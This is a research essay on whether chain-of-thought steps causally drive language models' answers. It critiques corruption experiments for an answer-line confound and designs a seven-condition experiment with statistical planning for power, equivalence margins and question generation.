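Garcia ignored minus signs when scoring Qwen 2.5-7B because it often answered −260 when the right answer was 260. This correction raised its accuracy with a correct answer line from 65.5% to 99%, and the rate at which it gave the number in a wrong answer line from 30% to 100%. Its accuracy with a wrong line was zero either way, so the main finding doesn't depend on the correction.

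The neutral sentences that replaced the answer line caused more trouble. One of them, "Therefore. Let me verify this computation", led Qwen 2.5-7B to reverse the sign in 94 of 100 answers and reduced its accuracy to 6%. Garcia then tried "The calculation above gives the result", which resulted in 27% accuracy, still far below the 61% the model scored with the answer line in place.

Sign errors may explain the fall from 61% to 27% better than Garcia's suggestion that the model needs the stated answer for many of these questions. In his other experiment, the same model scored 65.5% with an answer line and 32% without one before the correction, and 99% in both cases afterwards. The uncorrected scores are close to the 61% and 27% here. If sign errors caused most of the fall, the model could read the answer from the steps without needing it stated.

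Because of the low baseline, he also analysed only the 76 questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the answer line. Errors at the end reduced accuracy on these by 97 points with the line and 11 points without it. This selection favours questions that the model answers well without the line, so the 11-point drop may be too small for GSM8K in general, but the contrast is still very large.

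Phi-3-mini's results are even harder to explain. It scored 34% when the chain ended with the correct answer line and 90% when a neutral sentence replaced that line. Garcia attributes the lower score to answer text overriding the reasoning, but a model that copied a correct answer line would give the right number, so something must have gone wrong with the prompt or the scoring. In a further test with 500 GSM8K questions, three different neutral sentences gave accuracies of 61%, 70% and 75%, compared with 95% for the original line. An experimenter who removes the answer line should therefore try several replacements, and also try removing it without a replacement.

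### Which earlier findings are in doubt

The confound affects studies that give a model a complete chain, alter one part of it and treat the fall in accuracy as a measure of that part's importance. Accuracy may fall sharply when the end of the chain is altered because the stated answer has changed, and it may hold steady when other parts are altered only because the stated answer is still intact.

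Garcia says that his experiment repeats the procedure of Lanham and colleagues and reverses their conclusion, but the two procedures differ. Lanham and colleagues used multiple-choice questions instead of GSM8K, and their model wrote a new ending after each inserted mistake, so it had no original answer line to copy. The partial chains that Aravindan and Kejriwal gave their models also stop before the answer line.

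One of the tests by Lanham and colleagues is more likely to measure the effect of the final answer line. They cut each chain after every sentence, asked for an answer immediately and checked whether it matched the answer after the complete chain. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, and the model rarely reached its final choice before the last two sentences. On three sets of science questions, the chain changed fewer than 10% of answers. They interpret early agreement as a sign that the model had settled on a conclusion before writing the rest of the reasoning.

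The sample chain in the paper ends with "The correct answer is choice (D)". Cutting the last sentence of such a chain removes a stated answer, so if the model's answer changes at that point, it may be partly because the model has lost something to copy. In this example, the sentence before it already gives the result as 7.2%, and the model only has to find the matching option. The answer line also can't easily explain the differences between tasks if the chains for all of them ended similarly. Repeating the test without that last sentence would show how much it matters.

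### Garcia's three prerequisites

Garcia proposes three checks before anyone uses a corruption test to decide which steps matter:

1. Measure question-only accuracy, and confirm with a paired test that the chain improves it significantly (p < 0.05).
2. Record where each chain states the final answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

If the chains do state their answers, he also recommends repeating the test without those statements.

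A significance threshold is a crude way to apply the first check because the result depends on the number of questions. On Garcia's 60 specially written problems, the chain raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 8% to 18%, but the gain wasn't significant (p = 0.18). With several thousand questions, a two-point gain could pass. The size of the gain is more informative, as are separate results for the questions the model can't solve alone, which Garcia reports for the 32-billion-parameter model.

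The second check needs to cover more than the answer line. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which studies chains that one model writes and another reads, describes a stricter procedure. For competition problems with whole-number answers, a program finds the first place where the correct number appears by itself in the reasoning. For two other sets of questions, a language model looks for the first complete statement of the answer, and the researchers inspected 50 examples from each dataset to check whether the detection was reliable. In Leah's chain, the program would stop at 74 − 35 = 39, one sentence before the answer line. The program can stop too early if the same number appears in an unrelated calculation.

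Testing all three positions doesn't show whether the model needed the last calculation or copied the last number, because Qwen 2.5-3B's scores of 98%, 97% and 21% would be the same in either case. Only the comparison without the stated answer can separate these explanations, and it does so fully only if the number is also missing from the last equation.

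## An experiment that tells the three views apart

Most studies so far changed one or two parts of a chain, and each used its own models and questions, so their results are hard to compare. A single experiment can make all the changes on the same questions. It needs seven conditions, each run twice, once with the changes in the demonstrations and once with them in a partial chain for the question the model must answer.

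### Seven versions of Leah's solution

| Condition | In a demonstration | In a supplied partial chain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39 | (nothing) |
| Length-matched filler | . . . . . . . . . . . . 39 | . . . . . . |
| Masked values | 32 + 42 = □, □ − 35 = 39 | 32 + 42 = □ |
| Correct steps | 32 + 42 = 74, 74 − 35 = 39 | 32 + 42 = 74 |
| Altered form | 32 plus 42 = 74, 74 minus 35 = 39 | 32 plus 42 = 74 |
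| Calculation errors | 32 + 42 = 76, 76 − 35 = 39 | 32 + 42 = 76 |
| Both changes | 32 plus 42 = 76, 76 minus 35 = 39 | 32 plus 42 = 76 |

In the demonstration version, the model sees several solved problems in one of these styles and then answers a new question. In the supplied-chain version, it gets Leah's question and the text in the last column and must give the final number immediately. For longer problems, the experimenter supplies every step except the last.

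Neither version has an answer line, because a model could copy from it. The demonstrations end with the result of the last step, and the supplied chains stop before the correct answer appears.

All the demonstrations end on the right number, even those with calculation errors. Those need a second false sum, 76 − 35 = 39, to get back to the right number. Without it, the examples would show wrong answers as well as wrong sums, which was the problem with Ye and colleagues' experiment.

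In the supplied-chain version, the model must give the number immediately because otherwise it would often work out 74 again, and masking the 74 would have little effect. A second run can let the model continue freely in the five conditions with steps, to measure how often it corrects or bypasses a false sum.

The two versions need separate analyses because false sums in the demonstrations test only what the model learns from examples. If the demonstrations mask the values instead, the model should leave them out of its own chain, which also tests whether it needs to write them.

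### Keeping the changes comparable

Changing 74 to 76 replaces one number, whereas writing "thirty-two plus forty-two is seventy-four" replaces the whole step. If the rewritten step did more harm, the size of the edit could be the reason. The mask, the altered form and the calculation error therefore each replace only one item in the supplied steps in the table. The experimenter should check that they also use the same number of tokens.

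An additional condition can replace all the numerals with number words. If this does less harm than one wrong digit, the size of the edit can't explain the difference. If it does more harm, the result would be ambiguous, because Reddy and colleagues found that unfamiliar number formats can themselves cause miscalculations.

Each form also needs several wordings, such as "32 plus 42 = 74" and "32 + 42 makes 74". The experimenter can assign one wording at random to each question and keep it when combining both changes. If a single wording causes nearly all the harm, the problem is probably that wording rather than format in general.

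The masks also need a second wording, because boxes may confuse the model, as asterisks may have done in the experiment by Prabhakar and colleagues. Writing "32 + 42 = the total" hides the same value in fairly ordinary English.

For the supplied chains, the filler has as many dots as the correct steps have tokens. In the demonstration version, the experimenter inserts dots after each new question to match the length of the chain the model wrote for it in the correct-steps condition. Counting filler is worth adding because it worked better than dots in one of Brauer and colleagues' tests.

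The same script should score every condition. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), changing the rule for extracting answers raised one model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. Responses also need the compliance checks described earlier, especially those from models that fill in the masks.

### What to calculate

Write a(correct) for the accuracy with correct steps, and likewise for the other conditions. The main quantities are:

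| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total gain, G | a(correct) − a(direct) |
| Share kept with filler | [a(filler) − a(direct)] / G |
| Share kept with masked values | [a(masked) − a(direct)] / G |
| Format cost | a(correct) − a(altered) |
| Correctness cost | a(correct) − a(errors) |
| Interaction | [a(correct) − a(altered)] − [a(errors) − a(both)] |

The interaction is the drop in accuracy from changing the format when the sums are right, minus the same drop when they are wrong. If it is zero, the effects of changing the format and of making the sums wrong add together. It would be positive if, for example, a false number misled the model less when it appeared in an unfamiliar format.

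The loss from replacing correct values with wrong ones has two parts: a(correct) − a(masked) is the loss from not having the right value, and a(masked) − a(errors) is the further loss from having a wrong value rather than a masked one.

### What each view predicts

These predictions are for the supplied-chain version. They describe each view in its pure form, as the whole explanation of the gain.

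| | Format view | Arithmetic view | Extra-token view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share kept with filler | Near zero | Near zero | Near 100% |
| Share kept with masked values | Near 100% | Near zero | About the same as with filler |
| Format cost | Possibly large | Near zero | Near zero |
| Correctness cost | Near zero | As large as the total gain, or larger | Near zero |
| Result that would count against it | Masked steps do no better than filler | Masked steps keep most of the gain, or false sums do no harm | Filler adds little, although correct steps of the same length add a lot |

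The format view doesn't clearly predict a large drop in accuracy when the layout changes, because another clear layout might work just as well. Masking the steps is a fairer test of that view, since it keeps the layout and removes only the values.

But masked steps also keep the plan. "32 + 42 = □" shows which two numbers to add, so an advantage over filler could come from the plan rather than the layout. An extra condition with a masked step that isn't part of the solution, "42 − 32 = □", would help distinguish these explanations. If that step helped as much as the useful one, the plan would be unlikely to explain the advantage.

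In the demonstration version, the predictions for filler and masked values stay the same, but false sums no longer distinguish the views, because the model can still write correct sums. If accuracy does fall, counting the false sums in the model's own chains would help show whether it copied the errors.

The result will probably be mixed. A model might keep 10% of the gain with filler and 30% with masked values, while the rest depends on the numbers. All three views would then be partly right, and the experiment would show roughly how much each explains for that model and those questions.

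### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model answers 2,400 questions in the supplied-chain version. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Condition | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 720 | 30.0% |
| Filler | 792 | 33.0% |
| Masked values | 1,008 | 42.0% |
| Correct steps | 1,680 | 70.0% |
| Altered form | 1,656 | 69.0% |
| Calculation errors | 600 | 25.0% |
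| Both changes | 588 | 24.5% |

The total gain is 70 − 30 = 40 points. Filler keeps (33 − 30) / 40 = 7.5% of it, and masked steps keep (42 − 30) / 40 = 30%.

The format effect is a drop of 70 − 69 = 1 point, and the correctness effect is a drop of 70 − 25 = 45 points. Of those 45 points, the model loses 28 because the right value is missing and 17 more because a wrong value takes its place. The interaction is (70 − 69) − (25 − 24.5) = 0.5 points.

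To test the format cost, the experimenter compares the two conditions question by question:

| | Right with altered form | Wrong with altered form |
|---|---|---|
| Right with correct steps | 1,380 | 300 |
| Wrong with correct steps | 276 | 444 |

There are 300 + 276 = 576 discordant items, or 24%. With this many, McNemar's test can use a normal approximation:

z = (300 − 276) / √(300 + 276) = 24 / 24 = 1.0

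This gives p = 0.32, so there is no clear evidence of a format cost. That alone doesn't show the cost is negligible, because a small experiment would often give the same result even if the cost were large. The experimenter also needs the standard error of the difference:

√[576 − (300 − 276)² / 2,400] / 2,400 ≈ 0.010, or 1.0 point

The 90% interval is then 1.0 ± 1.645 × 1.0, or about −0.6 to 2.6 points. If the experimenter had decided beforehand that a difference under 3 points would be too small to matter, the two forms would count as equivalent.

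Suppose the filler result consists of 312 questions answered correctly only with filler and 240 answered correctly only without it. Then z = 72 / √552 = 3.06 and p = 0.002. This is strong evidence that filler helps, but filler still explains only 7.5% of the gain.

If 1,320 of the 1,800 wrong answers after calculation errors are the numbers the false sums lead to, such as 41 in Leah's problem, the model has used the false values. But if the wrong answers are scattered, the errors may only have disrupted its output.

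The arithmetic view best fits these invented results. Most of the gain disappears without the values, and steps with false values produce worse results than no steps at all. The format view could still explain part of the 9-point advantage of masked steps over filler.

### Why the shares need care

The shares don't have to add up to 100%, because each comes from a separate comparison. In the example, masked steps keep 30% of the gain, the format loss is 2.5% of it and the correctness loss is 112.5%. A correctness loss above 100% only means that the model does worse with false sums than with no steps.

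Masked steps also include extra tokens, so their 30% may already include the 7.5% from filler. Adding the two could count that benefit twice.

A share becomes unreliable when the total gain is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. Suppose accuracy is 92% with direct answers, 93% with masked steps and 94% with correct steps. The masked share is 1 / 2 = 50%. If the direct score were 93.5% instead, the share would be −0.5 / 0.5 = −100%.

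Published results can have the same problem. The share kept for Jin and colleagues' nonsensical demonstrations would be −333%, although the accuracies differed by less than three points.

Medical and social researchers have studied a similar ratio, the proportion mediated, which is the share of an effect that passes through an intermediate cause. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* reports that this ratio is unstable with fewer than 500 participants, can fall below zero or exceed one, and can look large when the underlying effects are trivial. In the simulations in *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, the ratio's bias didn't shrink steadily as samples grew from 10 to 1,000.

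The experimenter should therefore report the differences in percentage points first. A sensible rule is to report shares only when the total gain is at least 20 points and its interval is far from zero, though the threshold is a matter of judgement. To get an interval for the share, the experimenter can use a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing 2,400 questions at random with replacement, keeping each question's seven results together, and recalculating the share each time. The middle 95% of these shares form the interval.

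### How many questions to use

The number of questions depends on how often two conditions disagree. The 196 discordant items among Wang and colleagues' 800 questions give a rate of 24.5%. With this discordance rate as p_d, the number needed to detect a difference δ is

n = [z_{α/2} √p_d + z_β √(p_d − δ²)]² / δ².

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the z values are 1.960 and 0.842. A difference of 5 points requires

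n = [1.960 × √0.245 + 0.842 × √(0.245 − 0.0025)]² / 0.0025 ≈ 767.

*Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* uses this formula to plan a comparison of two screening tests. As a check, Miettinen's formula, from *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, and a more general one from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) both give about 760.

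Showing that two conditions agree takes more questions. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests. One tests whether the difference is above −3 points and the other whether it is below +3, and both must succeed. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between −3 and +3. If the true difference is zero and m is the margin,

n = p_d (z_{1−α} + z_{1−β/2})² / m² = 0.245 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.03² ≈ 2,330.

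The formula uses 1.282 because either test can fail. To keep the total risk of failure at 20%, each test can fail only 10% of the time. Singh's planning formula uses 0.842 instead, which lets each test fail 20% of the time. It would give about 1,680 questions here, but the actual power would be only about 60%. Singh says one of his comparisons needs 2,730 questions at a 2-point margin, but it would need about 3,780 for 80% power.

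GSM8K's 1,319 test questions are enough to detect a 5-point difference but not to show agreement within 3 points. At this discordance rate, they could show agreement within about 4 points.

The rate varies widely, as the table shows. The lowest figure is the median Singh found when comparing compressed models with their originals on GSM8K. The next comes from Yeom and colleagues' comparison of two reasoning instructions. The last is the rate expected if two conditions each had 50% accuracy and unrelated errors.

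| Discordant items | To detect 5 points | To show agreement within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | 240 | 730 |
| 14.6% | 460 | 1,390 |
| 24.5% | 770 | 2,330 |
| 50% | 1,570 | 4,760 |

A small pilot is the best way to estimate the rate. If there is no pilot, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that the variance of the difference on a question is often close to a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy of one of the two models. For Wang and colleagues' accuracy of 48.5%, the rule predicts a variance of 0.250, and the variance calculated from their counts is 0.237.

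These are the minimum numbers for showing agreement, because they assume a true difference of zero. If the altered form lowers accuracy by 1 point, showing that the drop is below 3 points takes about 3,800 questions. The interaction is also hard to estimate because it combines four accuracies. With 2,400 questions and discordance near 24%, its standard error would be about 1.4 points if its two component differences are uncorrelated, so the experiment could reliably detect only interactions of about 4 points or more.

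### Choosing the tests in advance

The experimenter should set the margin before seeing any results. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found that none had a margin declared beforehand. The size of the margin also matters. *NOLLI* (2026), which uses puzzles in English and Korean, found significant language differences of up to 4.8 points for four models, but counted the languages as equivalent because its margin was 10 points. Here, a margin that wide would allow a loss from the format equal to a quarter of the total gain in the worked example.

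Experimenters also need to choose a version of McNemar's test in advance, because the choice can decide a close result. The exact test, which earlier sections used, is rather conservative. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, and *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that it had considerably more power. For Yeom and colleagues' split of 24 against 12, the mid-p version lowers the p-value from 0.065 to 0.047.

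Seven conditions allow 21 pairwise comparisons, and about one of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if the conditions had no effect. The main analysis of each version needs only four comparisons: filler versus direct answers, masked steps versus filler, correct steps versus masked steps, and correct steps versus steps with calculation errors. The equivalence test for the altered form is separate.

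Holm's method corrects for running all four tests. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 4, the next below 0.05 / 3, and so on until one fails. At the strictest threshold, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,090 questions. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can apply the correction. Its simulation option is more suitable here than its quick power formula, because the simulation allows for shared question difficulty while the formula treats the two conditions as separate samples.

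### Sampling more than one answer

A model that samples its tokens can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Running the correct-steps condition twice measures how often this happens. If 20% of answers switch between right and wrong across two identical runs, a 24% discordance rate between two forms is mostly sampling variation.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In Miller's formula, the number of questions needed is

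n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

The ω² term is the variance, across questions, of the true difference between conditions A and B. The σ² terms are the sampling noise in each condition, and K is the number of answers per question. Wang found that sampling noise was usually the larger source of variance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over the answers to each question reduced the smallest detectable difference in a paired comparison from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

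For this experiment, adding new questions is usually a better use of the budget than collecting several answers to each question. If two thirds of the variance were sampling noise, collecting four answers per question would halve the number of questions needed for the equivalence test, from 2,330 to about 1,170, but it would take 4,680 responses per condition instead of 2,330. Repeated answers are more useful when questions are scarce.

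Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Miller advises against lowering it to remove the noise, because doing so can change the model's average accuracy and make the questions differ more from one another. An experimenter who uses greedy decoding should therefore limit the conclusions to greedy decoding.

The supplied-chain version allows a better method because the model writes only a number. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the experimenter can score each question by multiplying the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens. Miller recommends using such probabilities for tests without a written chain because they eliminate sampling noise. McNemar's test requires each answer to be marked right or wrong, so it doesn't apply to these scores or to averages over several answers. The experimenter instead divides the mean difference by its standard error, √(Var(d)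 / n), where d is the difference in scores on each question and n is the number of questions.

### Generating the questions

Many current models already score near the maximum on GSM8K, and its problems may be in their training data. Newly generated problems avoid both difficulties and can supply the thousands of questions the equivalence test needs.

Liu and Ran (2026), in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, built 2,000 such problems, 100 for each combination of three to six digits and two to six operations. They started with random six-digit expressions that never produce a negative intermediate value, then replaced the numbers with shorter ones while keeping the operations and brackets. A language model turned each expression into a word problem, and the researchers kept only problems that passed checks on the numbers and the answer.

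This table gives the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B with written steps, in percent:

| Digits | 2 operations | 3 operations | 4 operations | 5 operations | 6 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 97 | 89 | 85 | 87 |
| 4 | 95 | 92 | 91 | 80 | 82 |
| 5 | 84 | 71 | 56 | 42 | 31 |
| 6 | 73 | 58 | 51 | 27 | 21 |

The range is wide enough to find suitable problems for many models, but longer numbers aren't the best way to make the problems harder. When the same model wrote its solutions as code for another program to run, it still solved 92% of the problems with six digits and six operations, so most of its failures with written steps were probably calculation errors, not planning errors. A six-digit multiplication is itself a long calculation, with intermediate values that a single equation doesn't show.

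It is better to use short numbers, mostly addition and subtraction, and more steps, so that each step is easy for the model but the whole problem is hard to solve without writing out the steps. *Zipping the Thought* (2026) keeps numbers small by doing all its arithmetic modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. That would look odd in a story about chocolates, but rejecting problems with large values would have much the same effect. The paper's problem generator also shuffles the sentences and adds irrelevant quantities, which makes it harder to solve a problem by combining the numbers in the order they appear.

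In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026), a language model writes each problem together with a short program. The researchers run the program and keep the problem only if the answer has the required number of digits, which helps keep the answers similar in length. But the program can run correctly even if the problem's story is ambiguous, so a person should still read a sample of the problems.

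For each problem, neither the correct answer nor the answer that follows from the false sum should appear in the question or in any supplied step. Otherwise, a copied number could be mistaken for a calculated one. Leah's problem meets this requirement, because neither 39 nor 41 appears in the question or the supplied step. The answer that follows from the false sum should also differ from the results of common mistakes, such as leaving out a step.

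A pilot should measure accuracy with direct answers and with correct steps at several difficulty levels, so that the experimenter can choose a level with a large total gain. The main experiment then needs new questions from that level. Reusing the pilot questions that the model got wrong would exaggerate the gain, because the model may have missed some of them by chance.

Problems that share a story template are not fully independent, since a model that misreads the template may fail all of them. The standard errors should therefore be clustered by template. In one reading test that Miller examined, where many questions shared a passage, clustering made the standard error three times as large. Using many templates with a few problems each keeps the loss of precision small.

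With 2,400 questions, seven conditions and two versions, the experiment needs 33,600 responses from each model, not counting the pilot and any extra conditions. Most are a few tokens long.
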